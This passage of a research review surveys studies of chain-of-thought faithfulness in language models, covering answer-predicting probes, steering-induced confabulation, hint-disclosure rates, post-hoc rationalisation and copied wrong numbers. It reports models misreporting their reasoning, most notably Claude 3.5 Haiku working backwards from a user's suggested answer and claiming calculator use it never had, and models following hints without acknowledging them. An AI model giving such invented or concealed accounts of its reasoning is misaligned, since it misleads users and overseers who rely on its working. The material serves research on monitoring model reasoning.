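| Sport | 0.808 to 0.961 | 72.2% | 81.5% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 to 0.878 | 68.6% | 78.2% |

The AUC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 model-task combinations. For anachronisms and social rules, the final answer was almost completely predictable before the model wrote any of its reasoning.

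The probes scored lowest on logical deduction, where chain of thought helped slightly more than on any other task. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models work out these answers during the chain of thought. The comparison between tasks supports this only loosely, because chain of thought helped nearly as much with sport, where the probes did much better. Within logical deduction, the Gemma model that chain of thought helped more was also the one whose answers the probes predicted better. Gemma 2 9B gained 24 percentage points and had the highest AUC, 0.878, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest. Gemma 2 2B was right only 62% of the time, and the software picked its tokens at random, weighted by probability, so many of its answers may have been too close to chance for any probe to predict.

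### Removing or falsifying the working

The researchers also took 50 correct replies for each model and task, and replaced the working with three dots followed by "So the best answer is:". In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, the model changed at most 20% of its answers. The two exceptions were on questions about sport, where Gemma 2 9B changed 52% and Qwen2.5-1.5B changed 32%. A model that guessed would change about half.

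This shows that the models could usually reach the same answer without the working. Cox and colleagues treat it as direct evidence that the models had formed their answers before the working, but the models might have formed them only after the three dots, as Qwen2.5-7B presumably did when it had to solve the letter problems immediately. Qwen2.5-3B changed none of its 50 answers on logical deduction, although the probe predicted its answers only poorly in advance (an AUC of 0.69).

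In another test, GPT-5 made small changes to each model's written reasoning so that it pointed to the wrong answer. The models then changed 52% to 78% of their answers about anachronisms, the task on which the original reasoning had mattered least. They changed only 10% to 38% of their answers about social rules. The task therefore affects how easily misleading text overrides an early answer.

### Pushing the answer to the wrong side

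A probe direction that predicts the answer might not influence it. To test this, Cox and colleagues used steering, which Yang and Jia also used to make models retract answers. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and pushed it towards the wrong answer while it wrote its own working. At every token, they added a multiple of w to push it towards yes or subtracted one to push it towards no.

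A model correctly said no when asked whether it was plausible that Lionel Messi shot a free throw. When steered towards yes, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible. In a question about golfers, Mel finished above Ada. When steered, Qwen2.5-1.5B repeated this, then wrote that it meant Ada finished above Mel, and concluded that Ada came first. The researchers call this confabulation because the model makes up a false premise that supports the answer.

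In other replies, the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow. Gemma 2 2B was given a text in which limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall. It restated this correctly, then labeled "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

GPT-5-mini classified the replies whose answers had changed, and the researchers had it judge a random sample of 200 a second time. On the first pass, 47 of the 200 had a false premise and a conclusion that followed from it, and 40 had true premises and a conclusion that didn't follow. The study highlights these two patterns, but 108 replies, over half the sample, had both faults. Such incoherent replies became more common the harder the researchers pushed. GPT-5-mini labelled the other five replies sound, which must be mistakes because every answer was wrong. The second pass gave the same label 81.5% of the time.

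### Other explanations for the changed answers

A large enough change to a model's activations in any direction will damage its output, so Cox and colleagues also pushed in random directions, each at right angles to w and of the same length. These pushes changed many answers too, levelling off at around half, as expected from a model answering at random. Pushing along w changed more answers than the random pushes for every model and task. The gap was widest in the two largest models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, because random pushes affected them less.

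The researchers also argue that a broken model could not have written the confabulated replies, because inventing a premise to support a particular conclusion, as in the Messi example, still requires fairly good reasoning. This is convincing for replies of that form, but they made up under a quarter of the sample.

Steering may instead change the working, which then changes the answer in the normal way. The probe direction would then influence how the model reasons without representing an answer. Cox and colleagues reply that in cases like the limes, the answer changed even though the working stayed correct. But they were still adding w when the model wrote its final answer, which may have pushed it directly towards the word for yes or no. They acknowledge this and suggest that future work stop steering before the final answer.

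In the confabulated replies, the push affected the working and may have changed the answer only through it. When the conclusion doesn't follow from the working, the push affected the answer, but may have done so only at the very end. The researchers conclude that w affects the answer and is available before the working, but they don't claim to have altered the model's own process of committing to an answer.

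They also checked which words w makes more likely, and for the anachronism questions they found general concepts such as "impossible". The "pre-committed answer" may therefore be something like a representation of the sentence as impossible, which is enough to predict a yes or a no.

Steering had almost no effect on the one reasoning model tested, GPT-OSS 20B. The probe could read its answers well in advance only for anachronisms, and even then steering rarely changed them. A reasoning model may rely more on its written working, though another steering method might have had more effect.

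### How far ahead models plan

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for planning ahead across 12 sets of questions, from general knowledge to puzzles that take many steps. They used the reasoning model Qwen3-32B and a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct they had trained to write out its working for these tasks. Their probe was more flexible than a weighted sum, so it could have found answers that a simpler probe would miss.

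In one puzzle, the model reads a row of digits and has to say whether a certain digit occurs an even or odd number of times. Both models went through the digits one by one in their working. With one digit left, the probe was right 51% of the time, no better than chance. After the last digit, it was right 97% of the time for the smaller model and 94% for the larger. The models hadn't worked out the answer before the last step, even though the question gave them the whole row from the start.

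On questions of common sense and general knowledge, the probe could often predict the answer from the first few tokens of working, much as Cox and colleagues found. Xu and colleagues describe this early signal as a rough impression. On almost all the tasks, the signal was less accurate than the answer the model gave when told to reply without working, so it doesn't look like the product of finished reasoning.

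They also made the model skip its working and answer directly when the probe was confident within the first five tokens. With a strict threshold, Qwen3-32B skipped its working on 16.2% of the common-sense questions and on none of the digit-counting puzzles. Its average accuracy over all the tasks fell by 0.03 percentage points.

*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026) tested models on the full GSM8K test set of math word problems. When the models wrote out their working, Llama 3.1 8B got 84.6% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 89.2%. When told to give only the answer, they got 8.7% and 19.8%. The researchers then copied the activations at a single token of the written working into the last token of the answer-only prompt and let the model continue. For more than 99% of the problems, at least one such transfer led to the right answer,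 even where the original working had gone wrong.

That figure counts a problem as solved if any one of many attempts succeeds. For Llama, 16 layers and 150 tokens of working would give 2,400 attempts per problem. At any one layer, only 18% to 33% of the transfers succeeded on average.

Successful transfers mostly worked by making the model write out steps, although the prompt had told it not to. Llama was right 62.5% of the time when it responded with full working, but only 10.8% of the time when it responded with just a number, which is barely more than without the transfer. Transfers from the first quarter of the working succeeded most often overall, but only 9.1% of the time when the model gave just a number. The activations early in the working apparently contain something that gets the model started on a solution, but rarely the finished answer.

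### Which results apply to arithmetic

The letter problems are the most direct evidence on arithmetic, and they suggest that ordinary written working produces the answer. But they are very simple, with single digits and a fixed layout that the model copies from the examples. On harder calculations, a model is less likely to have the correct answer in advance, because it would have to compute a product like 4042 without writing anything down.

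A model could still commit early to a wrong number. Kudo and colleagues trained their probes to find the correct value, so the probes wouldn't have detected a wrong guess. This hardly matters on their problems, because the models nearly always ended with the right answer and must have dropped any wrong guess along the way. It matters more for calculations that a model gets wrong. Kudo and colleagues looked at some mistakes by Llama3.2-3B and often found the correct digit earlier in the activations. In one case B was 4, and the probes had picked up the 4 before the model wrote 0. They don't know why this happens, but suggest that the model may confuse a calculated digit with one copied from the question. An error like that arises while the model writes the working, so it doesn't come from a wrong answer fixed in advance.

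None of the four tasks that Cox and colleagues used was arithmetic, so their results don't show that a model invents false steps to reach a number it has already chosen. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* describes a closely related experiment in which steering models from three families towards one of the listed answers made them invent steps that supported it. But post-hoc reasoning was less common on questions that needed step-by-step mathematics.

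Some arithmetic questions are more like the yes-or-no tasks. "Is 9677 prime?" has only two possible answers, and GPT-4 leaned heavily towards "No" before doing any divisions. A small model might start its working with the same leaning, and a probe like Cox and colleagues' could test for it. A number that the user suggests could also influence the working from the start, because the model can read it in the question without calculating anything, as it could with the B = 2 that the probes always found.

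## The cosine of 23423: working backwards from a number the user supplied

The Anthropic researchers who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 also traced its reply to a problem for which the user had suggested an answer. Haiku worked backwards from the suggested number to find what an earlier step would have to be, then wrote that value down as if it had calculated it. The researchers compared this reply with two others, one in which Haiku did the calculation it described and one in which it seems to have guessed. Haiku wrote its working before the final answer in all three, so a reader can't tell them apart by their layout.

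### A square root and two cosines

One problem required the square root of 0.64, which is 0.8. The attribution graph shows that Haiku computed the square root of 64, which is 8, and used the result to produce the number it wrote. Anthropic therefore counts Haiku's written steps as faithful.

Another problem required cos(23423). Cosine repeats with every full turn of the angle, so a person working by hand would subtract 3,727 full turns from 23,423 radians and then calculate the cosine of the remainder to several decimal places. Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had no access to one. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation in the graph. They call this "bullshitting", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for statements made without regard for whether they are true.

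The researchers don't rule out a calculation that their method failed to detect. They also suggest that Haiku might favour certain digits because cosines are often close to 1 or −1. For a random angle, the cosine is above 0.8 or below −0.8 about 41% of the time, although those values make up only a fifth of the range. A guess based on this pattern would be better than a random one, but it wouldn't depend on 23423.

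In the last problem, Haiku had to multiply the same cosine by 5, and the user claimed to have calculated 4 by hand. The user also asked Haiku to double-check the result, according to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8, and 0.8 × 5 is 4, so the user's answer appeared to be right. The graph shows that Haiku got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5.

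The true cosine is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians and 0.921 if it is in degrees. Five times that is 3.78 or 4.60, so the user's 4 was wrong either way. A user who checked only that 5 × 0.8 = 4 would find no mistake. Someone who looked up the cosine in radians might even think 0.8 was 0.755 rounded, although Haiku had worked backwards from the user's 4 to get it.

Calculating the cosine takes far more computation than a model can do in one or two forward passes, and Haiku wrote out no intermediate steps. Although it was in the middle of a chain of thought, it in effect answered instantly.

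### Suppressing the 4 and changing the hint

The researchers tested the graph by suppressing groups of features in Haiku. Suppressing any group in the backward calculation made the groups that depended on it less active, as the graph predicted. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved Haiku's reply away from 0.8, and suppressing the features for 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8 made Haiku less likely to write the 8.

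This is weaker evidence than the journal experiment described earlier, in which the new digit was predictable. Suppressing the features for 4 and 5 might disrupt many calculations that involve those digits.

If Haiku gets the cosine by dividing the user's suggested answer by 5, a suggestion of 3 should produce a cosine of 0.6. When the researchers tried different suggestions, Haiku's working consistently ended at whichever number the user had given. When they did the same with the square-root problem, Haiku always found that the root of 64 is 8 and ended with the correct answer, though it sometimes second-guessed itself along the way.

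So Haiku followed the user's number when it couldn't do the calculation and resisted it when it could. This may be a general pattern, but one problem of each kind isn't enough to establish it.

The researchers describe the example as somewhat artificial. They already had a clear idea of what they would find, which made the analysis easier than checking a reply with no prior suspicion. They also can't explain why Haiku used the hint, since their method doesn't trace what directs the model's attention. They suggest that features related to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, may be involved, but the graph doesn't show any such features.

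### Hints that models follow without mentioning

Researchers can run this kind of test on almost any model because changing a hint doesn't require access to the model's activations. The method goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023), whose work *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises. The 2023 study's prompts included cues unrelated to the merits of the answer, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert or a set of solved examples in which the position of the correct option followed a pattern. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, the cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the models' written reasoning didn't mention them.

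Later studies turned this into a percentage. They ask the model each question with and without a hint and keep only the cases in which the hint changed the answer. They then calculate

disclosure rate = (changed answers whose working acknowledges the hint) ÷ (all changed answers)

Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic measured this rate for two reasoning models, using multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. The hints pointed to wrong answers, according to *Reasoning for No Reason*, another DeepLearning.AI article. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Working that left out the hint was longer on average than working that acknowledged it, so longer working is not necessarily more complete.

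Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 questions on academic subjects, once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint, for 41,832 runs. The hint influenced the answer in 10,276 runs, or about 29% of those that contained one. The disclosure rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it depended more on the model's family and training than on its size.

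Models were least open about what Young calls consistency hints (disclosed 35.5% of the time) and sycophancy hints (53.9%), though he had expected the lowest rates for hints hidden in metadata or grading code. Of the six types, sycophancy hints are the closest to the user's 4 in the cosine problem. But the 53.9% is uncertain, because Young reports that automated methods for judging disclosure barely agree on sycophancy hints. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between two of the methods was as low as 0.06.

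Young also searched the replies for keywords that acknowledge the hint. He found them in about 87.5% of the models' hidden reasoning but in only 28.6% of the answers shown to the user. He takes this to mean that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in the answer. The gap could have a simpler cause, since the hidden reasoning is usually much longer and so has more chances to contain a keyword. A model can also mention a hint without being influenced by it. Whatever the cause, a user who sees only the final answer is much less likely to learn about the hint.

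The influence of a correct hint may be even harder to detect. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 worked through 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If the same holds for arithmetic, a user who supplies the right number and asks the model to check it would rarely find out whether the model had calculated anything.

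*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced the answer. It tested three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, by telling them that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. The professor's opinion might lead a model to consider an argument it would otherwise have missed, and that argument might then determine the answer. The written reasoning would be incomplete but not invented. This defence doesn't apply to the cosine problem, because no argument about the angle led to 0.8.

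In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers planted a sentence in a model's hidden reasoning that told it to leave out something that would normally belong in the answer. One version told the model to avoid Einstein because he was human and it hated humans. A milder one gave the reason that pseudo-scientific groups had adopted his name. The study reports that the planted reasoning changed what the models wrote, but that their explanations didn't mention its influence. So a model's own account may leave out reasoning that researchers know affected its answer.

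### Reversed questions with no hint

All these experiments add something to the prompt or to the model's reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions. They asked models yes-or-no questions comparing two things, then swapped their order so that the correct answer changed from yes to no. A model that gives the same answer to both questions contradicts itself.

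In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to say whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and then whether the Salar is south of the river. It correctly answered no to the first, reasoning that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. It wrongly answered no to the second, arguing that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. Someone who saw only one of the replies might find its argument persuasive.

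The researchers built 4,834 such pairs on topics such as the locations of places, the release dates of films and the lengths of books. They asked 15 leading models, plus one without instruction training, to reason step by step, and collected 10 replies to each question. A single contradiction could occur by chance, so they counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions.

The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Suppose it gets *a* of its 10 replies right on the question whose answer is no, and *b* of 10 right on the question whose answer is yes. The number of times it says no is then

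a + (10 − b) = 10 + (a − b)

A gap of 50 points makes a − b equal to 5, so the model must give the same answer in at least 15 of its 20 replies.

The model also had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5% across the whole group of similar questions, such as all those asking whether one place is south of another. The question it did worse on had to be the one whose correct answer went against that lean. For example, a model that leans towards no should fail mainly on questions whose answer is yes.

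The researchers collected 200 replies to each of the questions about the river and the salt flat. Gemini answered no 198 times to the river question and 126 times to the salt flat question. It was therefore right 99% of the time on the first and at most 37% of the time on the second.

| Model | Reasoning mode | Pairs counted as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | No | 7.42% |
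| Gemini 1.5 Pro | No | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Off | 1.84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | No | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | On | 0.04% |

These are percentages of question pairs with a strong and consistent contradiction, so the share of GPT-4o-mini's explanations that were false could be higher or lower than 13%. The test would also miss cases where a model gives consistent answers but describes its reasoning wrongly, as Haiku did with 36 + 59.

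The models in the table with reasoning switched on have the lowest rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the cleanest comparison because it appears in both modes. Its rate fell from 1.84% without reasoning to 0.04%, or 2 pairs, with a thinking allowance of 1,024 tokens. When the researchers raised the allowance to 64,000 tokens, the rate rose slightly. The model had declined to answer some questions for lack of information under the smaller allowance, but with the larger one it kept writing and invented reasons to answer yes or no.

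The table is weaker evidence about model size. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku are the cheaper models in their families, but their developers haven't published parameter counts, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate was not far below Haiku's. Newer models didn't always have lower rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking had about four times the rate of Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, although the two were about equally accurate on these questions.

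### What else could produce a contradictory pair

Arcuschin and colleagues call the pattern implicit post-hoc rationalisation. They think the wording of a question makes a model lean towards yes or no, and the model then writes reasons for that answer. They say they haven't proved this direction of causation.

The main alternative explanation is that the wording affects which facts the model recalls. In many pairs, a model gave the same film different release dates in the two versions, and each date supported the answer it gave. Perhaps the order of the titles made one date more likely to come up, and the model then reasoned correctly from a wrong fact. The working would then be false but faithful, because the model would have used the wrong date to reach its answer.

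The researchers reply that in some cases a model kept its facts stable for one version of a question and altered them for the other, always in the direction of its general lean. They also trained probes and found that the activations partly encoded this lean before the reasoning began, much as in the earlier experiments on pre-committed answers. Both findings support their account more than they support random recall. But a slight lean may more easily influence a model that is unsure of a date, so both explanations could be right.

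They tested several less interesting explanations too:

- **Ambiguous questions.** The researchers filtered out pairs that had more than one reasonable reading. They also built 2,650 new pairs of places, matching longitudes closely when asking about latitude and the reverse. The main findings held for the six models they tested.
- **A forced choice.** Allowing the models to answer "N/A" slightly reduced the rate for most of them but didn't remove the problem.
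- **Random sampling.** GPT-4o-mini's rate stayed between 12.7% and 13.7% at three different temperatures. For the eight models with the lowest rates, the researchers collected 100 replies per question, and on average 76% of the unfaithful pairs still qualified. About a quarter of those pairs may therefore have been chance.
- **Errors by the judge.** Another model had classified each reply as a yes or a no. A stronger judge agreed with it on 99.3% of replies.

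Training a model to please its users is another possible cause. The rate was 3.25% for Llama 3.1 70B, which had no instruction training, and 2.09% for the instruction-trained Llama 3.3 70B. The comparison is rough because the two are different releases, but it suggests that a model can develop such tendencies from ordinary text.

None of these questions required much arithmetic, and all of them were yes-or-no questions, unlike the cosine problem.

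### Illogical shortcuts in competition mathematics

Arcuschin and colleagues also studied written mathematics, using 215 problems from the Putnam competition, a very hard exam for university students in North America. They looked only at solutions that ended in the correct answer. In some of these, the model made a clearly illogical step, didn't acknowledge it, and presented the result as proven. The researchers call this an unfaithful illogical shortcut. For example, a model might check a claim for a few small numbers and then treat it as true for all numbers.

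To find them, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking on, identify the steps that the written argument depended on and answer eight yes-or-no questions about each one. They then reviewed every flagged reply by hand.

| Developer | Non-reasoning model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off: 13 of 69 correct solutions (18.8%) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on: 5 of 114 (4.4%) |
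| DeepSeek | V3: 3 of 81 (3.7%) | R1: 2 of 172 (1.2%) |
| Alibaba | Qwen 72B: 10 of 41 (24.4%) | QwQ 32B Preview: 1 of 115 (0.9%) |

(The paper gives 8.7% for Qwen 72B and 2.4% for QwQ. It seems to have divided each model's count by the other model's total, so the table uses the corrected figures.)

Each developer's reasoning model had fewer shortcuts than its non-reasoning model, though most of the counts are small. Qwen 72B made many errors and seemed weak at the mathematics generally, while Claude's shortcuts were harder to spot.

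An illogical step might be a mistake that the model can't recognise. To test this, the researchers asked each model to judge its own flagged solutions in a new conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking and DeepSeek R1 found a clearly illogical step in every one of theirs. GPT-4 similarly rejected 13 as a factor of 9677 when asked separately. The weaker models did much worse. DeepSeek V3 found such a step in 1 of its 3 solutions, Qwen 72B found one in 3 of 10, and QwQ missed the only one it had. For those models, the shortcut may have been an ordinary error.

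The shortcuts also tended to recur on the same problems. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking attempted its 13 flagged problems twice more, 17 of the 26 new solutions contained a shortcut. Memorised solutions are an unlikely cause, because the model also took shortcuts on Putnam problems from December 2024, after its training data ended.

The researchers also looked for cases where a model makes an error in one step and then uses the correct value in a later step without acknowledging the error. They found these only in problems whose solutions the model had probably seen in training.

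## Small models that copy a wrong number and fail to notice it

A model that writes a wrong number partway through its working could still recover by redoing the calculation when it writes the final answer, or by checking its steps and correcting the mistake. In experiments, models with 1 to 4 billion parameters rarely did either.

### The last number in the working

Liu studied how Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B get from their working to their final answer. The models wrote out their working for 500 GSM8K word problems, and Liu compared each final answer with the last number in the working.

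| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matches the last number, all problems | 97.2% | 97.4% | 96.0% |
| Answer matches the last number, wrong answers only | 94.5% | 95.7% | 90.5% |
| Working ends with the correct number | 66.4% | 45.0% | 65.8% |
| Accuracy when it does | 99.7% | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| Accuracy when it doesn't | 3.0% | 0.4% | 2.3% |

Each model's accuracy was therefore almost the same as the share of problems on which its working ended with the right number. If a model wrote 17 × 24 = 396 in the bakery problem, its working would end with 246 ÷ 6 = 41, and it would almost certainly answer 41.

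Liu treats the match on wrong answers as a sign of copying, because a model that worked out its final answer separately should sometimes give a different number. But a model that redid the last step and got the same wrong result would also give the last number in its working, so Liu edited the working to distinguish between these two possibilities.

### Editing the working

Liu took correct working for problems that each model had solved, changed some of the numbers, and used the edited text as the start of the model's reply. The model then had to write only the final answer. The bakery versions in the table are invented examples of each edit.

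| Working given to the model | Bakery example | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 17 × 24 = 408. 408 − 150 = 258. 258 ÷ 6 = 43. | 100% | 99.6% | 60.4% |
| Every number false except the answer | 22 × 17 = 530. 530 − 195 = 335. 335 ÷ 7 = 43. | 100% | 99.1% | 58.0% |
| Correct steps, false answer | 17 × 24 = 408. 408 − 150 = 258. 258 ÷ 6 = 55. | 7.6% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
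| Correct steps, no answer | 17 × 24 = 408. 408 − 150 = 258. | 39.9% | 18.3% | 5.8% |

(The rows cover slightly different sets of problems, because some edits didn't work on every problem.)

The second row shows that the models did about as well with steps that didn't make sense as with correct ones, as long as the right answer was still there. In the third row, the steps were correct but the last number was wrong. Qwen and Llama wrote the wrong number more than 90% of the time, and Gemma did so 57% of the time.

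Removing the false number helped all three models. Without it, Qwen finished the calculation from the correct steps on 40% of the problems, but it almost never did so when there was a number to copy. When the last number was false, the correct steps did not raise Qwen's accuracy above the 10.6% it scored with no working.

Cutting off the working also makes it look unfinished, which might itself lower a model's score. When Liu added a closing sentence with no number in it, Qwen and Llama scored only slightly higher, at 46.1% and 19.7%. Gemma rose from 5.8% to 21.3%, so its low score in the last row was partly due to the format.

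### Which wrong numbers the models copy

In another test, Liu kept the correct working but added a sentence with a wrong number, such as "Therefore, the answer is 45" after working that arrives at 72. Qwen and Llama copied the wrong number 95% of the time when it was one more or one less than the right answer. When it was a random number with the same number of digits, Qwen copied it 88% of the time and Llama 87%.

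Gemma copied these numbers only 19% and 12% of the time. These rates may be too low because they cover only the 196 problems on which Gemma could handle the altered format. Gemma's 57% in the earlier test suggests that the rates were also lower because 72 was still in the text, so Gemma could copy that instead. In the earlier test, the false number replaced the right answer everywhere in the working, and Gemma would have had to calculate the right answer itself.

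Qwen and Llama don't copy whatever number comes last. The wording around the number makes a large difference.

| Text added after correct working | Qwen2.5-1.5B copies X | Llama-3.2-1B copies X |
|---|---|---|
| A standard phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is X" | 89.3% | 87.7% |
| "But wait, actually it should be X" | 77.0% | 84.6% |
| X alone | 44.8% | 26.0% |
| "Note: X" | 20.6% | 33.9% |

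Some of this copying is reasonable, because the text is part of the model's own reply and "actually it should be X" is how a real correction would read. A model that ignored such sentences would also ignore its own corrections. When the added number was a subtotal from an earlier step, Qwen copied it 86% of the time and Llama 25%.

Accuracy also depends on where the right answer appears. Liu shuffled the steps and moved the one that contained the right answer. When that step came first, Qwen answered correctly 61% of the time and Llama 67%. These figures rose to only 69% and 77% when it came three quarters of the way through, but to 99% and 96% when it came last. With that step fixed at the end, shuffling the others lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. The order of the steps mattered much more in logic puzzles with a letter as the answer, where there was no final number to copy.

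Liu also looked for the parts of Llama that do the copying. Each layer contains several attention heads, parallel units that each pass selected information between tokens. Switching off the five heads that attended most strongly to the right answer lowered Llama's accuracy from 99% to 79%, while switching off five random heads had no effect. Of the 21 wrong answers, none was a plain copy, and 14 were two or three times the right answer. In Qwen, the copying was spread across more heads, and Liu had to switch off 17 to cut accuracy roughly in half.

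### Copying from working that is correct

When the working is right, copying its last result into the answer is sensible, because recalculating would only add another chance of error. A person who has just written 258 ÷ 6 = 43, for example, doesn't divide again before writing "The answer is 43".

Liu's edits also don't show that the written steps compute nothing, because they test only what happens after the working is on the page. The model still had to produce the 43 at some point, and Liu makes no claim about what it computes while it writes the steps. The letter problems studied by Kudo and colleagues suggest that models calculate each result as they write it, then retrieve it from the text when they need it again. Together, the two studies indicate that these small models make most of their errors in the written steps, before they reach the final answer.

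The copying causes trouble for anyone who grades a model's working step by step. Liu points out that working with correct steps and a false last number could pass most of the check but would lead a small model to the wrong answer.

Two larger models copied the added wrong number less often. Qwen2.5-7B copied it 9.5% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B between 4.5% and 31.7% of the time, depending on the type of number. Falsifying every number except the answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 100% to 95%, and Llama-3.1-8B's to about 80%, so Llama-3.1-8B made some use of the intermediate steps. Liu calls these results preliminary because they cover only two models.

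Reasoning training seems to have a smaller effect. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B still copied the wrong number 71% of the time.

### Two numbers that agree

A model that copies its last result could still catch a mistake by checking the steps. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) examined how four small models check a simple sum. They gave each model a short word problem with a worked solution and asked whether the reasoning was valid. The model had to reply with a single word, so it gave its verdict without writing out any working.

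Each problem added two single-digit numbers whose total had two digits. The researchers put a wrong number in the sum, in the sentence stating the final answer, or in both.

| Solution shown to the model | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples. | 60.5% | 99.0% | 87.7% | 89.5% |
| 5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples. | 59.0% | 98.5% | 86.4% | 89.4% |
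| 5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples. | 12.4% | 3.4% | 12.3% | 41.0% |

To score a point, the model had to reject the solution with the error and accept the same solution without it. Random guessing would score 25% on average, and accepting every solution would score zero. Three of the models scored below 25% on the last row because they usually accepted both solutions.

All four models completed every sum correctly when the researchers gave them only the equation up to the equals sign, so the sums weren't too hard for them. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a version of Qwen with extra training in mathematics, could do the addition and caught nearly every mismatch, but it accepted almost every solution in which the same wrong number appeared twice.

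### How the models compare the digits

Bertolazzi and colleagues ran each model on pairs of solutions that differed only in the error, to find what produces the verdict. They estimated how much each connection between the model's components contributed to the difference in verdicts. Fewer than 0.1% of the connections were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour on these problems, and most of these were in the middle layers, at the position of the number in the last sentence. The estimates are approximate, so the method may have missed some connections.

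Several of the connections involved attention heads that the researchers call consistency heads. One is in layer 12 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which splits 16 into two tokens, 1 and 6. When the sum gives 13 and the last sentence gives 16, this head attends strongly from one 1 to the other, but not from the 6 to the 3. When both numbers are 16, it attends strongly at both digits, just as it does when both are 13, the correct answer to 5 + 8. The head responds to whether the digits match, regardless of whether the sum is correct.

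The researchers then tested whether these heads affect the verdict. They ran Qwen on solutions with 16 in both places and replaced the attention patterns of six consistency heads with patterns from solutions where only the sum was wrong. Qwen then rejected many more of the solutions, and the same kind of change had a similar effect on the other three models. The researchers also multiplied the new patterns by 3.1 to 3.4, which made the intervention stronger than anything the heads normally produce. The experiment shows that the heads can change the verdict, but it may overstate their usual influence.

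The false explanation in the bakery problem would pass this kind of check. Longer working gives a model more numbers to match, but matching them can't reveal a wrong product that the model has used consistently in later steps.

### Checking before calculating

All four models can work out that 5 + 8 is 13, so the correct sum should be available for the check. Bertolazzi and colleagues think the models compute it too late for the check to use. They trained probes to read the correct sum from the activations at each layer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers, the probes succeeded only in the higher layers, while the consistency heads are in layers 12 and 13.

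When attention in layer 12 reads from an earlier token, it receives the activations that entered layer 12 at that token, which don't include anything computed in later layers. The consistency heads therefore can't use a sum that appears only in layer 22, even at later tokens, unless the model writes the sum down first. These models couldn't do that because they had to give their verdict immediately.

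The researchers tested this account by copying activations from a later layer of Qwen to an earlier one. They took the activations in layer 22 at the first digit of the wrong sum, the 1 in 16. The model predicts the next digit at that token, so its activations there should contain the correct one, 3. They added these activations to layer 1 at the following token, the 6, which made both digits available for comparison in the middle layers.

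Qwen's accuracy on solutions where the same wrong number appears twice rose from 12.4% by about 81 percentage points. (The paper's figure is "81%", but a relative increase would bring accuracy to only about 22%, too low to fit its description of the gap as closed.) Accuracy on solutions with only the sum wrong didn't fall much, so the change didn't simply make Qwen reject everything.

The same repair worked well for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3-Mini, but only modestly for Llama-3.2-3B. The researchers attribute the weaker result to the simplicity of their method. Llama also represents a number like 13 as a single token, so there may be no separate first-digit position whose activations encode the second digit.

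The timing may not be the whole explanation. Phi-3-Mini was the best at catching matching errors, and the probes could partly read the correct sum in its middle layers, which fits the timing explanation. But probe accuracy was also moderate in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which was the worst at catching them. A model may have the correct sum early enough and still not use it in the check. The study covers only additions of two single digits, so it doesn't show how these models would check a product or a longer calculation.

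### The same mistake in a user's message

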